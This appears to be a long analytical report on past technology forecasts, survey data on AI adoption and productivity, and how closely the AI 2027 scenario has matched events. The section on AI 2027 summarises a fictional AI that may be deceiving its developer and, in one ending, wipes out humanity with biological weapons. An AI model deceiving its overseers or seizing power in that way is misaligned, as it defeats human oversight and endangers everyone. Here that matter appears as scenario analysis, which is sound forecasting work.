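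Conversely, some inventions that people remember as revolutionary produced no clear jump in the trends AI Impacts checked, so counting jumps does not show how many upheavals occurred. Deaths from syphilis in the United States were already falling before doctors had much penicillin. The printing press mainly made book production grow faster. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend.

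It is hard to say how common jumps are in technology generally. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one large, clear jump, but AI Impacts had picked trends that it thought likely to contain them. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which starts from a broader list of 50 technologies, estimates that about four would pass AI Impacts' tests, and suggests that even this is too high. Even if jumps are rare, one may be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump, though Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

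### Forecasts that were too fast

In March 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". It argued that computers and automatic machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with very little labour, and that the government should therefore guarantee everyone an income. Unemployment in the United States instead fell from 5.2% that year to 3.5% in 1969, and the number of payroll jobs rose from about 58 million in 1964 to about 158 million in 2024. The committee was partly right about factories, which employed about 17 million people in 1964 and fewer than 13 million in 2024, while making far more. But it wrongly assumed that displaced workers would not find other jobs.

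A year later Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do." In 1985 computers could play good chess and advise on a few specialised problems, but they couldn't hold an ordinary conversation or tidy a room. Simon had also been too optimistic in 1958, when he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, almost 30 years after their deadline.

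In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, AI tools help to read many kinds of scan, but American hospitals still can't find enough radiologists, and they offered a record number of training places in 2025. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Radiologists also choose which scans to order, carry out procedures and talk to patients and other doctors. Those who started training in 2016 qualified only in the early 2020s, so the shortage would now be worse if hospitals had taken his advice.

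Forecasts about driverless cars went wrong to very different degrees.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened fully driverless rides to the public in 2020 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
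| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels will carry paying passengers in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: private car ownership will all but end in major American cities by 2025 | Most households in almost every large American city still own a car |
| Elon Musk, 2019: a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with employees on board |

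Brin's forecast was off by about three years, which is good for a technology that didn't yet work. Zimmer's was much further off, because it depended on a huge fleet of working cars and on millions of people being willing to sell their own. All of these forecasters had investors or customers to impress, so their public dates may have been more optimistic than their private ones.

### Forecasts that were too slow

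In 2000 the International Energy Agency expected the world to have 18 gigawatts of solar power by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. The actual total was more than 700 gigawatts. The agency's later projections were also too low. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares them with the outcomes. Each projection started from the latest figure for yearly installations and assumed that installations would stay near that level, but they grew every year.

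The IEA calls these projections scenarios, not predictions, because they show what would happen under particular policies. But under the same assumptions, its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate while its projections of solar growth were far too low, according to a study of the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 reported by pv magazine. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* notes that most models of the energy system have also underestimated how fast renewable energy would spread and overestimated its cost. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods, describes a comparison covering six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than either experts or formulas had forecast, though the formulas were more accurate.

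The world was on course to install nearly 600 gigawatts of solar power in 2025, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The IEA's long-range outlook from that year again predicts roughly level installations, averaging 540 to 650 gigawatts a year until 2035, according to TaiyangNews's *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. This forecast has better support than the earlier ones because China and the United States have changed their solar policies, but the agency's record is still a good reason to doubt it.

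Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would match the best contestants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard exam for North American undergraduates, by about 2050, and would routinely prove theorems worth publishing in top journals by about 2060. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Skilled forecasters in a 2022 tournament had given this a chance of about 2%. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best human score was 90.

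The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026. Armstrong and Sotala had chosen it as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They were right about that, but the proof came much earlier than most people had expected. Their other example, the P versus NP problem in computer science, was still open at the start of December. The proof doesn't fully settle the survey's forecast about theorems, because the question also required AI to choose which theorems to prove, and mathematicians had posed the Riemann hypothesis long ago. Still, the researchers surveyed in 2016 were clearly too cautious about AI proving theorems, while Simon and Newell had been far too bold.

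Solar power spread quickly partly because each panel works as soon as its owner connects it. Mathematics has a similar advantage, since a computer can check a formal proof within minutes and an AI system can try many approaches without putting anyone in danger. Hinton and the carmakers were forecasting technologies that had to be safe for patients or pedestrians and satisfy regulators. Six well-known cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the earlier evidence about which technologies spread fast.

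### Warnings that people act on

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so 2000 looked the same as 1900. In the 1990s, engineers warned that these programs could miscalculate pensions, reject valid bank cards or shut down equipment when the date changed. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that the warnings had been a false alarm, but many engineers credited the repairs.

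When people act on a warning, the outcome alone can't show whether the warning was accurate. Suppose an analyst gives a payroll system a 90% chance of failing if nobody repairs it and a 2% chance if somebody does. The company repairs it, and everyone is paid on time. That result fits the 2% estimate but doesn't test the 90% estimate, so a second analyst who put the risk without repairs at only 10% would look just as accurate. Vanston, in *Better forecasts*, goes further and argues that the best forecasts often don't come true, because decision makers act to prevent the predicted outcomes.

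The Y2K problem was real. When engineers set the clock forward on copies of unrepaired systems, some of them failed. A few errors also got past the repairs. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The strongest evidence that people overspent on fixing the problem comes from countries such as Italy and South Korea, which prepared much less and also had little trouble. But these countries benefited from software that international suppliers had already fixed, so we can't infer from their experience what would have happened if nobody had acted.

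Any forecaster whose predicted disaster fails to arrive can claim that the warning prevented it. That claim is credible only if people took action that would have worked. This defense doesn't work for "The Triple Revolution", because Congress never guaranteed everyone an income, or for Hinton's forecast, because hospitals kept training radiologists.

### The forecasts people remember

Lists of famously bad predictions are useless for judging forecasters because they leave out the successes. If a magazine prints the 20 silliest failures from 1,000 forecasts, its readers see a failure rate of 100%, whether 350 of the forecasts came true or 900. Successful forecasts are also easy to forget because they come to seem obvious. Hardly anybody is now impressed that Kahn and Wiener expected businesses to use computers everywhere, but their forecast of human hibernation still seems ridiculous.

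Timing adds another bias, because forecasts of early change can be proven wrong sooner. If one person predicted in 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010 and another predicted 2060, the first was wrong by 2011, but the second can't be shown to be too early until 2061. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 failed predictions in 2012, all of which necessarily had dates that had already passed. A record like that will always make forecasters look too optimistic, even if many of the remaining predictions are too late. Those errors become visible only when the technology arrives ahead of schedule, as happened with mathematics.

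People also choose examples to suit their argument. Someone who doubts that AI will change much soon can quote Simon and Hinton, and someone who expects rapid change can quote the solar forecasts. Reviews that cover a broader set of forecasts find that some overestimated change and others underestimated it. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) looked at American forecasts since 1950 and found that the factory-integration systems of the 1980s had disappointed, while manufacturers took up the internet in the 1990s far faster than forecasters expected.

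### Predicting what a technology can do and what it will change

Forecasters seem to be better at predicting technologies than their effects. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those decades with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Expertise in the subject made no difference to accuracy.

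Mullins found the same pattern, with a success rate of 37% for technology forecasts and 18% for economic ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because about half the economic forecasts came from scenarios and games, which did poorly in general. Population forecasts did best, at 41%, so not everything about society is hard to predict. Most people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born, whereas an economic forecast depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

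Forecasts that a technology will exist are often more accurate than forecasts that people will use it. Mullins points out that a forecast of flying cars by 2010 came true, because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be common did not. Kay gives the example of automated shops, which Kahn and Wiener's institute had expected. They were technically feasible by 1998, but customers didn't want them.

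Simon is an exception. He was badly wrong in predicting that machines would match human workers within twenty years. But in the same book he argued that automation would not cause mass unemployment, because the economy would create other work for people, and he was right about that for at least the next half-century.

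## How fast is AI being adopted?

Between a quarter and nearly nine tenths of businesses were using AI in 2026, depending on the survey. Most of these figures are compatible, because the surveys cover different businesses and count different things as use. Individuals also adopted AI sooner after its launch than they did the personal computer or the internet. But most people use it for a small part of their work, and its effects on productivity and jobs are still hard to find in the data.

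### Why the surveys disagree

The largest American source of data on AI adoption is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a panel of 1.2 million (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* compiles the results. The Ramp AI Index instead uses payment data from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, to measure the share of its customers that paid for an AI product in a given month.

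The consulting firm McKinsey surveys people about their employers, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) presents the results alongside the American figures. The UK figure comes from *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), and *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* (Saxton, 2026) reports the main results of that research. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives in four countries.

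| Source | Who is counted | What counts as use | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| UK government, from Saxton | 3,503 private businesses with five or more staff | The business says it uses AI | January to April 2026 | 32% |
| Ramp | Over 85,000 US businesses on its platform | A payment for AI during the month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
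| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey, from Benaich | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Much of the gap comes from who is counted. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and a company that size counts as a user even if only one department uses AI. The Census Bureau mostly surveys small firms, because most firms are small. Ramp's customers have already chosen to manage their spending through a technology company, so they probably adopt new software more readily than the average business.

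Payment data and surveys also measure different things. Benaich points out that a firm can use a chatbot without paying for it, or pay for a subscription that its staff rarely use. Ramp thinks its own figure is too low because it misses free tools and personal accounts.

Measured AI adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot to write a job advertisement could reasonably have said no. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argued that this wording was why the official rate had stayed between 3% and 9% for two and a half years. The bureau then began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18%, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. Ramp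 was right that the old question missed a lot of use, but the new one closed only part of the gap between the official rate and Ramp's. The rest probably reflects Ramp's unusual customers.

In October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again to comply with an executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The national figure went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents so far.

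The adoption rate also depends on whether you count firms or workers. Suppose a town has 90 shops with 5 employees each and 10 factories with 100 each. If 14 shops and 4 factories use AI, 18% of firms use it, but those firms employ 470 of the town's 1,450 workers, or 32%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found the same percentages nationwide in the winter of 2025–26.

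Even the second percentage counts people whose employer uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves, and leaves out people who use it without their employer's involvement. In the working paper, staff used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function.

It is easy to read too much into short-term changes in these series. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart by the investment firm Apollo that showed AI use among large American companies falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Under the broader question, AI use among companies with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

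### Computers, the internet and AI

The best-known comparison with earlier technologies covers individuals rather than firms. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. In August 2024, they asked about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, using the wording of government surveys that had asked about computers from 1984. They measured adoption from each technology's first mass-market product, which was ChatGPT (November 2022) for AI and the IBM PC (August 1981) for personal computers. For the internet, they measured from the opening of the network to commercial traffic in April 1995.

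About 39% of adults were using generative AI after two years, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the PC after three. The latest figure from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which continues the survey behind the 39% estimate, is 60.8% for August 2026. AI therefore passed 60% in less than four years, while the internet took about six.

Nearly all of AI's early lead over the PC came from use outside work. In 2024, 28% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, close to the 25% who used a PC at work three years after the IBM PC came out. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference at home to cost and portability. The IBM PC started at $1,565 (more than $5,000 in today's money) without a screen or disk drive. ChatGPT had a free version from launch and worked on phones and computers people already owned. AI has since pulled ahead at work too, reaching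 about 44% of workers in a third of the time PCs needed, according to the tracker.

So the comparison is partly between buying a machine and visiting a website. Hundreds of millions of people did start using AI quickly, but that shows little about how fast people will adopt anything that needs new equipment, such as household robots.

Other surveys of the public are less consistent. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that 49% of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026. Edison Research (2026) put the share using one weekly at 52% that same month and 65% by May. Weekly users can't outnumber all users, so either at least one of the February figures is off or the two surveys reached different kinds of people. A gain of 13 percentage points in three months would be extraordinary, and the Harvard tracker shows no comparable rise.

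### How steep is the curve?

It is possible to compare these series more fairly by using the slope of the S-curve, as Griliches did for hybrid corn. If everyone will eventually adopt, so that the ceiling is 100%, the slope between two dates is:

b = [ln(Y₂ / (1 − Y₂)) − ln(Y₁ / (1 − Y₁))] / number of years

Here Y₁ and Y₂ are the shares using the technology at the start and end of the period. Ramp's figure rose from 43.8% to 55.9% in a year, which gives ln(0.559/0.441) − ln(0.438/0.562) ≈ 0.24 + 0.25, or about 0.5. The table applies the same calculation to the other series, including figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

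| What spread | Start | End | Slope per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for producing goods or services, US firms (Census Bureau) | 3.7%, September 2023 | about 10%, late 2025 | 0.5 |
| AI in any function, US firms (Census Bureau) | 17.3%, November 2025 | 25.0%, November 2026 | 0.5 |
| Paying for AI, US firms (Ramp) | 43.8%, September 2025 | 55.9%, September 2026 | 0.5 |
| AI, firms in OECD countries | 8.7%, 2023 | 20.2%, 2025 | 0.5 |
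| AI, UK firms (Saxton) | 16%, 2025 | 32%, early 2026 | 0.9 |
| Generative AI, US adults (Harvard University) | 39.4%, August 2024 | 60.8%, August 2026 | 0.4 |
| Internet, US population (Bick and colleagues) | 20%, 1997 | 60%, 2002 | 0.4 |
| Personal computer, US adults (Bick and colleagues) | 20%, 1984 | nearly 70%, 2003 | 0.1 |

The American business series give very different figures for how many firms use AI but similar rates of growth. At a slope of 0.5, hybrid corn took eight years to go from 12% to 88% of a district's land. That is quick for a major technology, though farmers in the best corn districts switched about twice as fast. The Census series had about the same slope before and after its question changed, so adoption by firms has not visibly accelerated as the models improved. The UK is the exception. Its rate doubled in a year, and another survey would help to show whether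 that pace is real.

AI use among individuals has risen only slightly faster since 2024 than internet use did in the late 1990s. AI is ahead mainly because it had about twice as many users after two years as the internet did, which fits the explanation that people already had the devices they needed to use it.

These slopes depend on the assumed ceiling, which is the share of firms that will ever use AI, and the data so far fit a ceiling of either 50% or 100%. If only half of American firms will ever find AI useful, the slope for the newer Census series is closer to 0.7, and adoption is already halfway to its limit. With a ceiling of 100% and a slope of 0.5, three quarters of American firms would be using AI in early 2031.

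Firms' plans don't point to a sudden jump either. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that took businesses' predictions of their own AI use from Census Bureau surveys and checked them against what happened over the following half-year. Going by what businesses predicted in the third quarter of 2023, the share using AI should have risen by more than a quarter, but the increase was only 14%. Their predictions had become more accurate by the end of 2025, when just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months and just over 21% were.

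### How much people use it

In their 2024 survey, Bick and colleagues also asked workers how many days they had used generative AI in the previous week, and for how long on those days. They estimated that it assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all American working hours. The version they published in 2026, also called *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, gives 1% to 7% for late 2024, so comparing the first estimate with today's figure would exaggerate the growth.

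The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reports a more consistent series in its FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* The share of workers who had used AI for their job in the previous week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, and the share of working hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%.

Dividing the second pair of numbers by the first gives a rough measure of how much the average user relies on AI. If users work a 40-hour week, AI assisted about 5.8 of those hours in 2024 and 6.4 in 2026. The tracker's August 2026 figures, 5.3% of hours and 40.5% of workers, give about 5.2 hours, but a drop of that size between surveys may just be noise. Over the two years, nearly all the growth in assisted hours came from additional users, and there is little sign that existing users handed over much more of their work.

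Executives spend even less time using AI. More than two thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it regularly, but they averaged only an hour and a half a week.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call current adoption "widespread but shallow". People use AI in a great many occupations and tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it. Two people with almost the same job often differ in whether they use it, so something other than the technology's abilities must be keeping many workers from using it. Employer encouragement is probably one factor. In the 2024 survey, 83% of workers whose employer encouraged them to use generative AI did so, compared with 7% of those who reported no encouragement, though some employers may have encouraged it because their staff were already using it.

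Firms use AI in a similarly limited way. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, not to take over those tasks.

A small group of companies uses AI far more heavily than the rest. Among Ramp's paying customers in September 2026, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee per month on AI, less than the usual $20 price of a single chatbot subscription. A typical firm in the top 1% spent $9,568 per employee, about 600 times as much. Average spending can therefore rise quickly while most firms barely change what they do.

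That concentration makes AI companies' revenue hard to interpret. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Google took about five years to make a similar climb in the 2000s. Revenue this large is good evidence that some customers value AI enough to pay a lot for it, but it doesn't show how many customers there are. Revenue can also understate growth in use when prices fall. Among firms that track their AI usage through Ramp, the volume of text and other data that models processed grew by 37% in the four weeks to 23 October 2026, while spending on it grew by 9%.

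### What AI can do, and what firms get from it

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its use. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

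Even on the slope measure, which isn't inflated by a starting percentage near zero, the Index rose about six times as fast as adoption by American firms. Part of the gap is due to timing, because a model that came out in November can't have affected a survey from the summer, and few firms reorganise around a new model within weeks.

There are also reasons to think the gap will not close on its own. A freelance project comes with a brief, the necessary files and a finished product that the client can judge, but much of a company's work has none of these. An agent that meets the standard on 41% of projects still fails on most of them, so somebody has to check everything it produces, and a firm saves money only if checking and repairing the work costs less than having a person do it.

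AI has changed work most in software, but even there, other steps now limit how fast work gets done. In Peck (2026), *AI's anti-change agents*, the workplace consultant Brian Elliott says that AI has made writing code faster but hasn't sped up deciding what to do with it. He says almost every company has seen individuals report gains that don't show up in the organisation's results. Peck also reports that banks are holding back because they could be liable if an AI agent bought something the customer didn't want.

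Workers on the Harvard tracker reported that AI saved them time equal to 2.1% of all working hours in August 2026. If they had spent all that time producing more, American output per hour would be about 2% higher than without AI. That would be a respectable gain for a technology less than four years old, but the estimate relies on self-reports. Workers used AI for 5.3% of all working hours, so the reported savings imply that it makes them 40% more productive while they use it. The median gain in the five randomised studies that Bick and colleagues relied on in 2024 was 25%. AI has improved since those studies, so the workers could be right, but people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools they used are now out of date, but people presumably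 still find it hard to judge their own speed.

Even a real time saving may not benefit the employer, since someone who finishes a report an hour early can spend the hour on something else. In *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. McKinsey's respondents were more positive, with 37% crediting AI with some improvement in operating profit. Benaich notes that these are self-reports, not estimates of how the companies would have done without AI. Peck quotes the Apollo economist Torsten Slok, who found that profit margins and revenue per worker had been flat at large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. This is weaker evidence against savings from AI than it sounds, because if competing companies all cut their costs, they may pass the savings on to customers through lower prices.

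Some data do link AI to higher productivity. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that industries that used more AI had faster productivity growth in recent years, to a similar degree in Europe and the United States. They don't claim that AI was the cause, and industries that adopted AI quickly, such as software and finance, might have grown faster anyway. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* similarly found that firms that used AI more broadly were doing better commercially, but it has the same problem, because a thriving firm can more easily afford to experiment. The J-curve described earlier could also be hiding gains, but nobody has yet shown that it is.

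### Jobs

Few firms say that AI has changed how many people they employ. Tabarrok reports the results of two rounds of a Census Bureau question about AI's effect over the previous six months.

| Period | Employment increased | Employment decreased | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

Most of these firms weren't using AI, so a large majority was bound to report no change. But even if every change occurred at the 18% that were, only about one in nine of those firms would have cut jobs, and slightly more would have added them. The UK's statistics office found a smaller share, with 4% of British businesses using AI saying it had reduced their headcount (The Next Web, 2026).

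These surveys count firms rather than jobs, so a bank that cuts 10,000 jobs and a florist that cuts one each count as one firm. The surveys may also miss people companies never hired. A manager who decides not to replace a departing junior analyst may not attribute that to AI, particularly if the budget was also tight.

Payroll records avoid that problem. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. They compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year for a company can't explain the result. Other causes could still have affected the same jobs. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and programming is among the most exposed occupations. *Mind the Gap* found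 no clear link between an industry's use of AI and changes in its employment, although an industry's total employment can stay level while employment of its youngest workers falls.

In the Census working paper, firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in changing their operations, were more likely to report job cuts. Workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to cuts after controlling for those two factors. This suggests that larger effects might appear in firms that use AI more widely or change their operations more. The result is a correlation, though, and a firm that was already planning to shrink may have bought AI to help. The pattern does fit the history of factory motors, which had little effect until owners reorganised the work around them.

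The executives in *Firm Data on AI* expected more change over the next three years. They predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Both groups predicted changes far too small to transform the labour market.

### Where AI is ahead of earlier technologies

People clearly started using AI faster than they did the computer or the internet, and OpenAI's revenue has grown faster than Google's did. AI is also spreading fast among American firms, but that has precedents, such as hybrid corn. There is little evidence that people's use of AI has deepened faster than their use of the computer or the internet did. The average user's reliance on AI has hardly grown since 2024, and few firms have handed it whole tasks.

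It is too early to compare the effects on productivity. The IBM PC was as old in 1985 as ChatGPT was in the autumn of 2026, and the American productivity boom came ten years later. Weak results in 2026 are therefore what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but they are little evidence against a forecast that AI will transform the economy in 2028. Another rise in the number of users wouldn't settle the question either. A sharp increase in the hours each worker spends with AI, or in the number of firms that let it do a job from start to finish, would be better early evidence of a break with the past.

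## How well have detailed AI scenarios predicted events so far?

The best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, has so far been roughly right about AI technology but somewhat too fast. Its authors calculate that events moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025 and at about 75% by August 2026. The scenario's most dramatic steps come in 2027 and later, so nobody can grade them yet.

### The story in AI 2027

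Five authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, wrote the story one period at a time, starting with mid-2025 and asking what would come next until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research.

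| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Companies sell AI agents that impress people but often fail |
| Early 2026 | AI assistants make OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster |
| Mid-2026 | China merges its AI projects into one national effort |
| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's best model |
| March 2027 | AI writes code better than the best human programmers |
| September 2027 | AI outperforms the best human AI researchers |
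| Around the end of 2027 | AI becomes superintelligent |

The gaps between the steps shrink because each generation of AI helps build the next. In October 2027, the public learns from a leaked memo that OpenBrain's newest AI may be deceiving the company. A small committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether to continue.

The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, the AI wins the government's trust, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts the suspect AI down and builds a safer one whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but as Astral Codex Ten explains, power goes by default to a few dozen technology executives and American officials. The authors wrote the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful path.

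### Scoring the pace

The authors grade the story with a "pace of progress" score, where 1 means events are moving as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. In the story, an AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, which gives a pace of 2/6, or about 0.33.

The accuracy of the scenario's predictions varied by measure, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04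 times as fast as the project's original model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as shown on a graph the project had published, which contained an error.

The overall score also depends on the averaging method. The authors grouped their 15 predictions by subject and averaged the groups, which gave 58 to 66%. A plain average gives 75% and the median is 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where the scenario was mostly on schedule. The authors chose the method with the lower score because they considered computing power a weaker indicator of AI capability than the other measures.

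At 65% of the predicted pace, the main events would come one or two years late. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors estimated a somewhat later range, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

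Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and used 75% as their central figure. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because they had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

Several of the misses were political. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that China had not merged its AI projects, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than OpenBrain is at that point in the story. The biggest numerical error was in how much the public cares about AI. The survey the authors chose to measure this showed no increase, though they suspect it was a poor choice.

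Few outsiders have graded these scenarios. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from the autumn of 2025, found that essentially every prediction for August had come true by the end of September. A one-month delay over the first six months means events moved at a little over 80% of the predicted pace, a more favorable result than the scenario's authors gave in their own grading. But the paper also described these as the easiest predictions to verify.

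A more serious objection is that the average obscures the measure most important to the plot, how much AI speeds up AI research. By the project's own estimates, that speed-up was only about 17% of what the story had predicted by the end of 2025. The authors attribute most of the shortfall to having overestimated how much AI was already helping when they published.

The pace looks better against the authors' median forecasts, which were later than the story's dates. In the story, AI able to outperform human experts appears about 30 months after publication. If it arrived in mid-2028, in line with Kokotajlo's median at the time, the average pace would be about 77% of the story's. If it arrived in mid-2031, in line with Lifland's, the pace would be 40%. A score of 65 to 75% falls between the paces implied by the two medians, nearer to Kokotajlo's.

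### How the authors changed their dates

The authors moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The table gives their median forecasts for an "automated coder", meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
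| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The ranges around these medians were wide. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would come before January 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after April 2030. Lifland's equivalent dates were June 2027 and October 2070.

The April change came partly from data and partly from judgement. New models had continued the fast growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Kokotajlo also reports, with colleagues, that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to manage tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year after a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him.

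By August the authors had become dissatisfied with task length, since nobody knows what length corresponds to full automation. They gave more weight to a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate, the waiting time is:

months = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Here U is the uplift today, U* is the uplift that an automated coder would give, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated U = 2, U* = 20 and D = 5, which gives 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. His overall median was earlier, partly because the full model allows for AI speeding up its own development.

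Today's uplift is the weak point because the evidence for it is inconsistent. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who find AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees' own estimates averaged 4. With everything else unchanged, the formula gives September 2027 for an uplift of 4 and May 2029 for 1.2.

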